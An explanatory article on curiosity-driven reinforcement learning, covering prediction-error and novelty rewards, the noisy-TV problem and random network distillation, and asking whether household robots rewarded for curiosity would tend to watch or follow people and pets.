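# Why novelty-seeking robots might be drawn to people, pets and other unpredictable things

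## How a robot is made curious, and why that might draw it to living things

A curious robot, in the technical sense, is one whose learning program rewards it for meeting things it cannot yet predict or has not yet seen. Engineers call this an *intrinsic reward* because the robot computes it for itself, rather than receiving it for doing a task. The idea dates from around 1990 and is useful because a machine that tries out unfamiliar things collects the experience it needs to learn. In a home, much of what stays unfamiliar is alive. A cat rarely crosses the room in exactly the same way twice, and toddlers are even less predictable. A curious robot might therefore come to approach, watch or follow people and animals although nobody asked it to. "Drawn to" here means a learned tendency to approach or watch, and does not imply that the robot feels anything.

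Most curious robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each step the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints, then chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions from observations. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of all future rewards, usually with a discount factor slightly below one that shrinks each reward a little for every step of delay. For example, a vacuum cleaner that earned a point per gram of dust might learn to go where the dust is. The procedure is the same wherever the reward comes from, so an engineer can add a second kind of reward without changing the rest.

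### Why a task reward is often not enough

Researchers add an intrinsic reward because task rewards tend to be rare. A robot that has to fetch a cup earns nothing until the cup is in the right place, and an untrained robot's movements almost never put it there. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, judged that hoping to reach a goal by chance is "likely to be futile for all but the simplest of environments". Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal, could step forward, turn or do nothing, and got one point for reaching the goal. Agents that learned from that point alone never found the goal in any trial, while agents that also received an intrinsic reward typically ended up reaching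 it every time.

The usual way of combining the two is a weighted sum, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, and many others write in the same form:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The engineer chooses β, the weight given to the intrinsic reward for curiosity. Burda and colleagues set it to 0.01, without tuning, for five video games in which points are scarce, and scores improved in four of them. Such a small weight can still matter because the intrinsic reward can arrive at every step, while the task reward may arrive only once an hour.

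Some researchers go further and train the robot first on intrinsic reward alone, giving it tasks only later. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in this way, on simulated bodies, a simulated robot arm in a kitchen and a game of gathering and crafting. Rewards based on prediction did best overall. In the game, an agent trained with the best of them reached 51 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the task, before it had practised the task itself. On many of the simpler movement problems, the two kinds of agent did equally well. These results give engineers a good reason to build such robots, so the side effects deserve attention.

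### What the robot predicts, and why it fails

To predict what it will sense next, a robot needs a *world model*, a learned component that makes the prediction from what the robot senses now and what it does. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, used the term for a module that learns to predict future inputs from earlier pairs of inputs and actions. After a few weeks in a flat, a robot's world model might predict that turning left in the hall will bring the front door into view, and that pushing the kitchen door will open it.

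*Prediction error* is the difference between what the world model predicted and what the robot then sensed. If the model predicted that the kitchen door would open and the door sticks, the error is large. A common measure is the squared distance ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − xₜ₊₁‖², where f is the world model, xₜ is what the robot senses at time t and aₜ is its action.

*Novelty* is how rarely the robot has met a situation like the present one, whether or not it could predict it. The standard novelty reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of encounters so far. The reward is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. The inside of a cupboard the robot has never seen open is novel even if its world model correctly predicts every plate. The socks in the washing machine are no longer novel after five hundred washes, if the robot counts every wash as the same situation, though it still cannot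 predict how they will tumble.

There are two kinds of unpredictability. *Reducible uncertainty* (epistemic uncertainty in the technical literature) comes from what the robot's model has not yet learned, and it shrinks with more data. A robot that has never heard the washing machine cannot predict when the spin cycle will start, but after ten washes it can. *Irreducible noise* (aleatoric uncertainty) remains however much data the robot collects, as with the roll of a die. Designers would like to reward the robot only for the reducible part, but as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) explain in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, the agent observes only its total error and cannot tell how much comes from each source.

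The line between the two also depends on the robot. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too few examples, real randomness, missing information or too simple a model, and training that fails to find the best model available. The third matters most for living things. Suppose a woman gets up from the sofa because the oven timer has rung in the next room. A robot without a microphone can't detect the timer, so her movement looks random to it. More data of the same kind won't help, and the effect on the robot's reward is the same as if she had tossed a coin to decide.

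### The noisy television

The best-known failure of artificial curiosity is the *noisy-TV problem*, in which a curious agent tends to stay with a source of randomness from which it can learn nothing. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model's expectations did not match reality. As the model learned, the mismatch and the reward would shrink, and the controller would get "bored" and move on. (Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first version to 1990.) Schmidhuber pointed out the flaw in the second paper of 1991. Where the environment contains chance, the model keeps making mistakes, so the controller keeps collecting reward for them and will concentrate on whatever is "inherently unpredictable". That paper proposed rewarding *learning progress* instead, meaning how much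 the predictions have improved. In a small artificial world with 100 states, the model's error then fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

Burda and colleagues later put a television into their nine-room maze, together with an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Unpredictable things that are already part of an environment can also attract an agent. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a post on the same line of work, describes an agent that learned to bowl very well without any reward for its score, apparently because strikes made the scoreboard flash in a way that was hard to predict.

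Hou and colleagues call the problem open. In the experiments in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), the original reward for raw prediction error failed completely once part of the environment was random. A *curiosity attractor* is anything that an intrinsic reward keeps drawing a robot back to, such as a television, a scoreboard or a dog.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about people and pets puts them in the place of the television. Spelled out, it runs like this:

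1. The robot receives a reward for prediction error or for novelty.
2. People and animals keep that reward high, and for longer than the other things around the robot do.
3. The robot can bring them into view, by moving or by turning its camera, and it learns to do so.
4. No other reward, and no built-in rule, outweighs the pull.

If all four hold, the robot will tend to approach, watch or follow living things.

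If staying near the dog brings more expected reward than anything else the robot could do, then the best policy is, by definition, to stay near the dog. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) give an exact example in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* Their imaginary machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display dark. The other reveals nothing about the alarm but keeps the display producing random digits and colours, by a rule the agent already knows. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent which maximises a reward for surprise always chooses the display, whatever the discount factor. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations also always chooses it if it adds up its reward over 64 steps or more. Both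 agents are working correctly, and they give up the only information worth having because doing so maximises their reward.

The proof covers only policies that are already optimal, and Viteri and colleagues say it does not show what a learning algorithm does in training. It also assumes an endless supply of surprise. Part of premise 2 is also mathematical, since even a perfect world model keeps making errors of a certain average size when it predicts something with irreducible noise. Everything else in the four premises is an empirical question, including whether a real cat is a source of such noise for a real robot.

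Premise 1 is about how a robot is designed, so someone who can read a particular robot's training code can check whether it holds. Researchers are still building such systems. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) applies rewards for prediction error to several robot arms, one of them with a human-like hand. The flying agent in *Remember to be Curious* (2026) learned from curiosity alone to explore 3D scans of real interiors, and it came to seek out doorways and return to junctions. Both systems worked in simulation. Nothing moves in the scanned interiors, so we can't tell from them how the agent would have responded to a resident.

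Premise 2 is harder because it is a comparison. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) describes a baby on a playground bench. The baby soon gets bored of a ball that lies still, and the merry-go-round is too regular to hold its attention for long. The leaves rustle at random, while the parent's face is complicated but follows rules the baby can learn. If that is a fair picture of living things, a robot rewarded for learning progress would favour the parent. But a robot rewarded simply for prediction error may well prefer the leaves, which never become predictable, to the parent, who gradually does. So it isn't enough for people to be unpredictable. They have to remain more rewarding than the curtains and the television to this particular robot, with its particular sensors.

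Premise 3 requires a robot with a body that can act on what it sees, though simple movements can be enough. The agent that Kim and colleagues built could only turn in place in the middle of a virtual room, but since it saw at most one moving thing at a time, turning was enough to choose what to watch. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence on whether a robot learns to use such freedom. The experiment placed a simulated infant, with no task to do, in a room with two balls and a scripted caregiver. If the infant turned towards the caregiver or a ball and held an arm out straight for five time steps, the caregiver started a game. An infant that acted at random set off a game in 39 per cent of episodes. The figure was 73 per cent with a reward for prediction error and 91 per cent with a reward for novelty. With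 two versions of a reward for learning progress, it was 42 and 14 per cent.

The breakdown by game complicates this apparent support. The infant with the prediction-error reward started hide-and-seek, by pointing at the caregiver, in 7 per cent of episodes, compared with 30 per cent for random behaviour. It mostly pointed at one of the balls, which the caregiver then rolled over, and knocked it back and forth between its own arms. It had in effect learned to use the caregiver to get balls. The experiment shows that an agent without any task can learn to set off another's reactions, but not that it ends up attending to the other.

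Premise 4 can be checked with arithmetic once the numbers are known, and they differ from robot to robot. Take β = 0.01 and an errand that needs 600 steps, gives a reward of 1 at the end and leads through rooms the robot already predicts perfectly, so that they give no intrinsic reward. If watching a lively dog gives an intrinsic reward of 0.2 per step, 600 steps of watching add up to 600 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.2, which is more than the errand gives. Discounting widens the gap, because the dog gives some reward at every step and the errand only at the end. If the dog lies down and the reward drops to 0.05 per step, watching gives only 0.3 and the errand is clearly better. These figures are invented, but the agents that eventually reached the goal of the maze despite the television suggest that a task reward can outweigh curiosity in practice too, at least once the agent has found it. If the robot's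 controller instead has a rule against coming within two metres of the dog, no amount of reward will bring it closer, although it may still stop at two metres and watch.

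## Prediction error: why unpredictable things keep paying

A robot rewarded for prediction error keeps receiving reward from irreducible noise after it has learned everything it can. A few lines of algebra are enough to calculate how much.

### The noise floor

Suppose the robot has to predict one number, y, such as how far a cat's head will have moved to the right one second from now. In a given situation y has a mean μ and a variance σ², which is the average squared distance from the mean. The world model predicts f. Since f − y equals (f − μ) + (μ − y), the squared error is

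(f − y)² = (f − μ)² + 2(f − μ)(μ − y) + (μ − y)²

Now average over many repetitions of the same situation. The middle term disappears, because the deviations of y above and below μ cancel out, and the last term becomes σ² by definition. This leaves

expected squared error = (f − μ)² + σ²

Training brings f closer to μ and can shrink the first term to zero. The second term does not contain f, so better predictions cannot reduce it. This remainder is the *noise floor*, and a robot with a squared-error reward receives it, on average, at every step for as long as it keeps watching. If the cat's head moves ten centimetres to the left half the time and ten to the right the other half, the best prediction is that it will stay where it is, so even a perfect model is wrong by ten centimetres every time.

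Mavor-Parker and colleagues showed the effect without a robot by training a network on pairs of handwritten digits. Pairs that began with a 0 ended with the same 0, and pairs that began with a 1 ended with a random digit from 2 to 9. The network could not reduce its error on the pairs that began with a 1, so these kept producing a much larger intrinsic reward than the others.

Some curiosity rewards instead measure surprise as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. As Burda and colleagues point out, the average reward can't fall below the entropy of the event. Even if the model has the odds exactly right, the reward averages 1 bit per toss for a fair coin and about 2.6 bits per roll for a die, so a robot with this reward would choose the die.

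A camera image contains thousands of numbers, and the lowest average squared error possible for the whole image is the sum of their variances. *Curiosity-Critic* gives a small example, which measures error as the distance between the prediction and the image rather than the square of that distance. Its noisy screen has 200 pixels, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability at every visit. The best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which is off by 0.5 each time, so the error never falls below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07.

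Summing prediction error over pixels gives the robot a reason to approach the cat as well as watch it. A cat at half the distance covers about four times as many pixels, so if each pixel stays as hard to predict, the reward is four times as large. This is an inference, and it applies less directly to the many systems that predict a compressed description of the image rather than its pixels. But Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, saw an agent of that sort get stuck close to walls with varied textures in a maze where it had no task. They suspected that it could change its view the most from there. It scored 87 on a measure of ground covered, while an agent that received no reward scored 217.

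Those walls stood still, so something other than irreducible noise can also keep the error up. The first term of the formula reaches zero only if the world model can make the right prediction. If the model is too simple, part of that term remains however much data the robot collects. A small network on board a household robot may never learn to predict how a toddler's arms will swing, and the robot would then keep getting rewarded for its errors.

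### A fan, a television and a cat

The size of the floor decides what the robot watches in the end, but the speed of learning decides how soon. In the following example all the figures are invented. After n observations of a thing, the robot's prediction error, and so its reward, is

N + L·exp(−n/τ)

Here N is the noise floor, L is the part of the error that the robot can learn away, and τ is the number of observations after which about 37 per cent of L is left. A fan turns regularly and is easy to learn, so N = 0, L = 1 and τ = 10. A television showing static produces only noise, so N = 1 and L = 0. A cat has habits that take a while to learn, but it also does things that the robot will never predict, so we assume N = 0.4, L = 0.6 and τ = 100.

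| Observations so far | Fan | Cat | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.40 | 1 |

At the start, the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. After a hundred observations of each, the fan gives almost no reward, while the cat still gives 0.62 per observation. Over the first thousand observations, the fan gives a reward of about 10 and the cat about 460, of which only 60 comes from the part that the robot learned.

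Static produces more prediction error than the cat throughout, but televisions seldom show it now, and in a home without it the cat produces the most. An ordinary programme would be more likely to compete with the cat for the robot's attention, since cuts between cameras are also hard to predict.

New things can still draw the robot away from the cat for a while. Suppose the robot has watched the cat a thousand times, and somebody brings in a second, different fan. The fan starts at 1 and stays above 0.40 for about ten observations, after which the cat is the better choice again.

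As the home becomes familiar, even the cat's reward drops by more than half, but a common engineering step keeps curiosity from losing its weight against the robot's errands. Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much its discounted total varies, which keeps the reward on a steady scale. If every intrinsic reward in the house fell to 40 per cent of its old size, the divisor would fall in the same proportion, and the robot would receive as much as before.

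### Why people look noisier than they are

The cat could have a floor of 0.4 even if its behavior were not random. In the formula, σ² is the variance that remains given what the robot can sense, and the robot's camera cannot sense the cat's intentions.

Take a man who comes out of his bedroom and goes to the kitchen if he is hungry and to the bathroom if he isn't. Write 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the bathroom. Someone who knew whether he was hungry could predict him perfectly, so the variance given his intention is zero. A robot that sees only the open door, and has seen him go each way equally often, faces a variance of 0.25, the same as for a fair coin. In general, the apparent σ² is the sum of two parts:

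apparent σ² = average variance once the intention is known + variance of the mean from one intention to another

The second part, which hidden intentions add, depends on the robot's sensors and memory as well as on the person. Burda and colleagues' agents predicted from the latest four frames. A robot built like that could not connect the man's walk to the kitchen with the kettle he had filled three minutes earlier, but a robot with a longer memory could. People also reveal where they are going by looking at a door before they walk to it, and a camera sharp enough to catch this would lower the apparent noise further.

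Big decisions add little to the robot's average reward, because the robot gets a reward at every step and most steps contain no big decision. If the man chooses between two rooms once every five minutes and the robot makes one prediction a second, the choice adds 0.25/300, or about 0.0008, to the average reward per step. While he walks down the hall, his position a second later is fairly easy to predict. If people have a high noise floor, it must come mostly from the small decisions they make all the time, such as reaching for a cup, turning to someone or shifting in a chair. A person talking with their hands would then give the robot more reward than one who keeps changing rooms.

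### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues added the television to their nine-room maze in 2018 because the problem had not shown up in their tests on games. The agent turned 15 degrees at a time, saw greyscale images 84 pixels square, and learned from 32 copies of the maze in parallel.

They tried two versions of the reward. In one, the world model predicted how a fixed random network would encode the next image. In the other, it predicted features that the system had learned in order to identify which action the agent had taken. The television slowed learning with both versions, but not always permanently.

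The researchers plotted the task reward, not the time the agent spent in front of the screen, so the attraction itself is inferred from the delay, with support from a demonstration that OpenAI published. Later accounts made the attraction sound more absolute. Savinov and colleagues wrote that the agent learns to switch channels forever, and Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* called the television irresistible. But in the Quartz article, Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, said that agents could sometimes leave the television when their surroundings seemed more interesting than the next channel. This is consistent with the noise-floor formula, because the first term is large for a room that the agent hasn't learned yet and can exceed the television's σ² for a time.

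*Curiosity-Critic* provides the missing measurement of where an agent goes. Its world is a grid of 900 squares. Each square in the learnable half always shows the same pattern, while the squares in the other half show the noisy screen of 200 pixels. All the agents started just inside the noisy half. Early in training, the agent rewarded for prediction error spent 11.2 per cent of its steps in the learnable half. That figure fell to practically zero by step 15,000 and stayed there until the run ended at step 35,000. An agent that moved at random spent 42.6 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. The prediction-error agent's final predictions for that half were no better than those of an untrained model.

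This world contains no task and nothing else to look at, so it shows the effect at its strongest.

### Noise in the room and noise on demand

The television in the maze had a fixed place and changed whenever the agent pressed a button. Hou and colleagues separate these properties into *state noise*, which occurs whatever the agent does, like a television left on, and *action-triggered noise*, which the agent causes, as when it uses the remote control.

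In simulations, noise tends to do more harm when the agent can trigger it. Hou and colleagues gave agents a 3D maze with either a wall of flickering pixels or an idle action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. All the existing methods they tested explored less with noise, and least with the photographs. In a second test, the agent drove a simulated car in a valley and had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the readings of its position and speed with random numbers. An agent with a prediction-error reward covered 90.9 per cent of the possible combinations of position and speed without this control, and 12.8 per cent with it.

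Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, used an even simpler trap. In a grid of four or six rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. An agent rewarded for prediction error explored more of the rooms than an agent with no intrinsic reward when this effect was absent, but explored little when it was present, because it could keep getting rewards from the random values without going anywhere.

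The most detailed comparison comes from Savinov and colleagues, who covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a random display. In some versions the display changed at every step, and in others only when the agent used a special action. Some of the triggered versions showed photographs of animals, but the agent's reward depended only on how hard the pictures were to predict. The table gives average scores in a maze where the goal was always far from the start and reaching it earned 10 points each time.

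| Display | Agent without curiosity | Agent with prediction-error curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Noise at every step | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Noise on demand | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| 3 pictures on demand | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 pictures on demand | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| 30 pictures on demand | 6.3 | 4.9 |

Curiosity helped in the clean maze and hurt with every kind of display, though the difference was slight with noise on demand. Even three pictures were enough to hurt performance, since the agent can know all three and still be unable to predict which comes next. A person who does only a few things, in no fixed order, could have a similar effect.

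In an easier version of the maze, however, the displays lowered both agents' scores by similar amounts. The agent without curiosity fell from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6, and the curious agent fell from 23.8 to between 6.9 and 10.5. Most of the loss must therefore have a cause other than curiosity, perhaps that a quarter of the view was useless.

Noise at every step did about as much harm in these mazes as noise on demand, which seems to contradict Hou and colleagues. The explanation may be that the display travelled with the agent. State noise has to be in a particular place to act as a curiosity attractor, and this display added the same reward everywhere. But it could still mask the smaller differences in reward that would otherwise have led the agent into new rooms.

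A cat is a weaker trap for the robot than noise it can produce on demand, because the robot has to go to the cat and follow it when it leaves. A household robot might find noise on demand in its own body. OpenAI describes experiments in which the controller sometimes repeated the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one, which made moving between rooms unpredictable. Wheels that slip on the edge of a rug could have the same effect on a real robot, which might then drive on and off the rug repeatedly instead of seeking out the cat.

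### A sleeper, a curtain and a man with a routine

None of these experiments measured how predictable a real person or animal is to a household robot. Answers for particular cases have to come from the formula, and some of them suggest that living things are not always the main attraction.

A sleeping adult should hold little interest for the robot. The chest rises and falls regularly, so the robot learns to predict it much as it learns the fan, and only the occasional change of position remains unpredictable. Suppose the sleeper turns over about once every half hour, each turn counts as a change of size 1, and the robot makes one prediction a second. The chance of a turn in any one second is p = 1/1,800, and the variance is p(1 − p), or about 0.0006. The variance for the cat in the invented example is some seven hundred times as large. Each turn produces a large error, but a robot that maximises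 its total reward will not wait half an hour for it. If the robot does linger in the bedroom, the cause may well be its camera, because poor light makes the images grainy and the grain is random.

The curtain is a much stronger competitor. Its movement follows the laws of physics, but the robot cannot measure the air that pushes it, so most of the movement looks random. Edwards gave Quartz a similar example, the way light shimmers off a waterfall. A curtain also fills a large part of the image and stays in place. On a windy day with the window open, a robot rewarded for raw prediction error may therefore prefer the curtain to a person reading in an armchair.

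The robot's preference would depend on whether the curtain is moving and whether the cat is awake. Suppose its prediction error never falls below 0.2 for the moving curtain or 0.4 for the cat when awake, but falls to zero for the cat when asleep. The robot would watch the cat while it is awake and the curtain while it sleeps. If the window is shut, the cat is the only unpredictable thing in the room, even if it is awake for only a third of the day. The argument that robots would be drawn to pets and people is therefore strongest in a quiet home, where little else moves unpredictably.

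The man with a fixed routine is the hardest case to judge. If he were equally likely to go from the bedroom to the kitchen or to one other room, the variance of that choice would be 0.25. If he goes to the kitchen on nine mornings out of ten, the variance falls to 0.09, and at ninety-nine out of a hundred it is about 0.01. A robot that predicted only which room he would enter next would soon get almost no reward from him.

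A man may eat the same breakfast at the same time for twenty years, but his routine does not determine how he holds the newspaper or when he scratches his ear. A world model usually predicts the next image, or a description of it, so these details can add to its prediction error. Burda and colleagues found that curiosity based on raw pixels did badly in every game where they compared it with other versions, and they suspected that small, irrelevant details dominated the error. To a robot with that kind of reward, the man could be almost as rewarding as a guest.

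## Novelty: why something that never looks the same twice stays interesting

Novelty depends only on how often a situation has occurred. A robot rewarded for novelty should therefore lose interest in a man with a fixed routine sooner than in a guest, provided it recognises his mornings as the same situation.

Novelty and surprise don't always occur together. A suitcase that somebody has just left in the hall is novel but hardly surprising, because the world model correctly predicts that it will still be there a second later. If the cat, asleep on the sofa, suddenly jumps to the windowsill where it spends much of its day, the jump is surprising even though the sight of the cat there is familiar.

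Modirshanechi (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a university lecture, puts the two definitions side by side:

novelty = −log p(what the robot sees now)

surprise = −log p(what the robot sees now, given what it saw and did just before)

In the first line, p is the share of past observations that looked like the current one. If the suitcase appears in one observation out of a thousand, its novelty is about 10 bits. If the model gave a 99 per cent probability that the suitcase would stay put, and it did, the surprise is about 0.01 bits. If the cat is on the windowsill in 30 per cent of observations and the model gave its jump a 1 per cent probability, the novelty is 1.7 bits and the surprise is 6.6 bits.

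### Counting what a camera sees

The count-based reward N^(−1/2), or 1/√N, comes from statistics. The typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of measurements N grows, so the reward roughly follows how wrong the robot could still be about a situation. Strehl and Littman used it in 2008 for a learner that counted how often it had tried each action in each situation. As Modirshanechi explains, they proved that with high probability most of the learner's choices come close to the best possible ones. A reward of 1/N falls too fast for that guarantee to hold.

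Counting requires situations that recur, and camera images practically never do. The light changes, or the robot stands two centimetres further to the left, and every image has a count of one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, which they derived from a model that assigns a probability to any image on the basis of the images seen so far. The program notes the probability ρ of the current image, trains the model on that image once, and notes the new probability ρ′. If the model were simply counting, with N earlier sightings among n images, the two numbers would be

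ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 1 to 2 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only from 1 to 1.1 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 10, because one more image changes a model little when it has already seen many similar ones.

The method can recognise an event even when its surroundings have changed. Bellemare and colleagues tested it on a video game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places on each crossing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are very scarce, an agent with the pseudo-count reward learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. *Count-Based Exploration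 with Neural Density Models* (2017) later used a neural network as the image model.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues found a way to reward novelty without counting anything. Their method, *random network distillation*, uses two neural networks and works as follows:

1. The engineer creates a target network with random weights and never changes it. It turns every camera image into a list of numbers, which have no meaning but are always the same for the same image.
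2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same image and tries to produce the same numbers.
3. The robot's reward is the squared distance between the two lists, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², where x is the image, f the target and f̂ the predictor.
4. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce this error on the images that the robot has collected.

The predictor learns to copy the target well only for images like those it has often seen. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit.

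The method avoids one form of the noisy-TV problem because the predictor only has to match the target's response to the current image, not predict what happens next. If someone keeps tossing a coin onto the table, the target's response to each image involves no chance, so σ² in the noise-floor formula is zero. After enough images of heads and tails, the predictor copies the response to both well, and the coin gives almost no reward. The same should hold for a television with three pictures, which was enough to hurt the performance of Savinov and colleagues' prediction-error agent.

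In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with random network distillation scored 8,152 on average, compared with 400 for an agent rewarded for errors in predicting features of the next image.

But a television with endless channels still produces images that the predictor has never seen. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2023) gave an agent a maze to search and an extra action that replaced its view with fresh white noise. They compared the reward from random network distillation at seven moments: two in front of the noise, three in front of ordinary walls and two in front of the red box the agent was supposed to find. The noise gave the highest reward, and the agent found the box less reliably than one without any curiosity. In the simulated car test of Hou and colleagues, an agent with random network distillation covered 45.5 per cent of states, but only 28.0 per cent when it had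 a control that produced random readings. The prediction-error agent's loss was much larger, although it covered twice as much ground to begin with.

Whether the reward ever runs out depends on how well the predictor generalises. A predictor that copied the target perfectly on every possible image would give no reward for anything, however new. Burda and colleagues concluded from the digit test that ordinary training does not produce such a predictor. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) nevertheless lists the gradual disappearance of the reward as a serious drawback of the method. A robot that had seen enough people in enough postures might therefore lose interest even in people it had never met.

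Moving things may hold such an agent's attention for some time. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it had learned to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull or walking in between laser gates. They suspected that such moments remained rare in its experience because they were hard to reach and survive. A pet that runs away when the robot comes close might stay novel for a similar reason.

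The second comes from a small grid world in which balls move about and the agent loses points for hitting them. Le and colleagues say that a curious agent may chase the balls instead of going to its goal. With random network distillation, the agent's average score was −0.14, on a scale where reaching the goal gives 1. The score rose to 0.71 when they added a memory that lowers the reward for prediction errors resembling earlier ones. An agent with no curiosity scored −0.27, lower than either curious agent. They did not report how often the agents chased the balls.

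### One person or ten thousand

How quickly a person stops being novel depends on what the robot treats as the same situation. For example, a robot might get a reward of 1/√N the Nth time it sees a situation. If it records the sofa only as "sofa", the hundredth sighting gives 0.1. If it describes a person by one of 20 postures, 50 positions in the home and 10 outfits, there are 20 × 50 × 10 = 10,000 different states, and each gives a reward of 1 the first time the robot sees it. If it instead records only "person present", the hundredth sighting of the person also gives 0.1.

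The table continues the example and assumes that all 10,000 states are equally likely. The figures for the detailed record are averages.

| Sighting | Sofa | Person, detailed record | "Person present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100th | 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000th | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

A robot that makes one observation a second and has company for three hours a day reaches its millionth sighting after about three months. Real people would become familiar sooner in some ways, because they spend most evenings in the same chair, but a new jumper adds 1,000 states at once. If the robot records two people together, the number of combinations rises to 100 million, so it would almost never see the same combination twice at a dinner party.

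The example favours the person because the robot records people in detail and furniture coarsely. A robot that used whole camera images as its states would treat every view of the sofa as new too. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about a household robot. Each of its images is unique because of trees moving outside the window, a clock or a television, so every count stays at one and the reward becomes meaningless. Such a robot would get the same reward wherever it looked, so it would have no reason to seek out people. For people to stand out, the robot's record must distinguish their postures but ignore the changing light on the wall.

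How a novelty reward defines a state can decide whether an agent learns anything. Henaff and colleagues tested an agent that received a reward the first time it met a state. When the state was the full observation, the agent failed completely because the observation included a step counter. When the reward used only the agent's position, the agent solved a task with several rooms but failed one that required using an object. When the reward used only the game's text messages, the agent failed the task with several rooms but solved the one that required using an object.

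An engineer can also let the robot learn what to record. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) imagine an agent in a busy city, where passing pedestrians and vehicles would keep creating new states and so earn it a large reward even if it did nothing. To prevent this, they trained a network to work out from two successive images which action the agent had taken, and used that network's description of the image as the state. The network tends to leave out anything the agent's actions don't affect, because it doesn't help identify the action.

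*Never Give Up* also introduced a maze whose walls change colour at random at every step, so the agent practically never sees the same picture twice. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) used a variant of this maze with an agent that described each situation only by what it controls. The situations in the agent's memory gradually came to cover the whole maze evenly. In a home, such a description should largely leave out a person who ignores the robot.

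### Starting afresh every morning

The counts described so far cover the robot's whole life. An *episodic bonus* is based only on counts from the current episode, which reset to zero when the next one starts. In a video game, an episode usually ends when the player dies or finishes. For a robot in a home, the engineer has to choose when an episode ends, and a natural choice would be a day or the time between battery charges.

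If the count resets daily, the robot treats the sofa as new every morning. If it sees the sofa 100 times a day, the rewards add up to about 18.6 a day and 6,800 a year. With a lifelong count, the same 36,500 sightings would bring only about 380. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wanted their agent to keep returning to familiar places, in case something remained to be learned there. They also multiplied the episodic bonus by a lifelong factor between 1 and 5, based on random network distillation. This factor can be above 1 while something is new, and it shrinks towards 1 as the thing becomes familiar. Because it never falls below 1, even a sofa that the robot has seen for years brings the full episodic bonus every morning.

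A daily reset makes both the sofa and the person novel again, but the person can appear in many more states. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 the first time it sees each state in a day, and nothing after that. The rooms and furniture provide 200 different views, and a person in that day's clothes provides up to 1,000 states. The robot might spend the early morning touring the rooms. Once it had seen all 200 views, the only reward left until the next day would come from whatever had changed, and most of that would be the person. It would probably start following the person around at about the same time every day.

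Engineers still have a good reason to use episodic bonuses. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared them with lifelong counts in a game where the agent had to get through several rooms. When the map was always the same, the lifelong count scored 0.99 and the episodic bonus 0.83. With ten different maps, the lifelong count scored 0.02 and the episodic bonus 0.78. The lifelong count failed because the agent had already used up the reward for a position on one map by the time the goal appeared there on another. Episodic bonuses also did better in photorealistic simulations of indoor spaces, where each episode used a different space.

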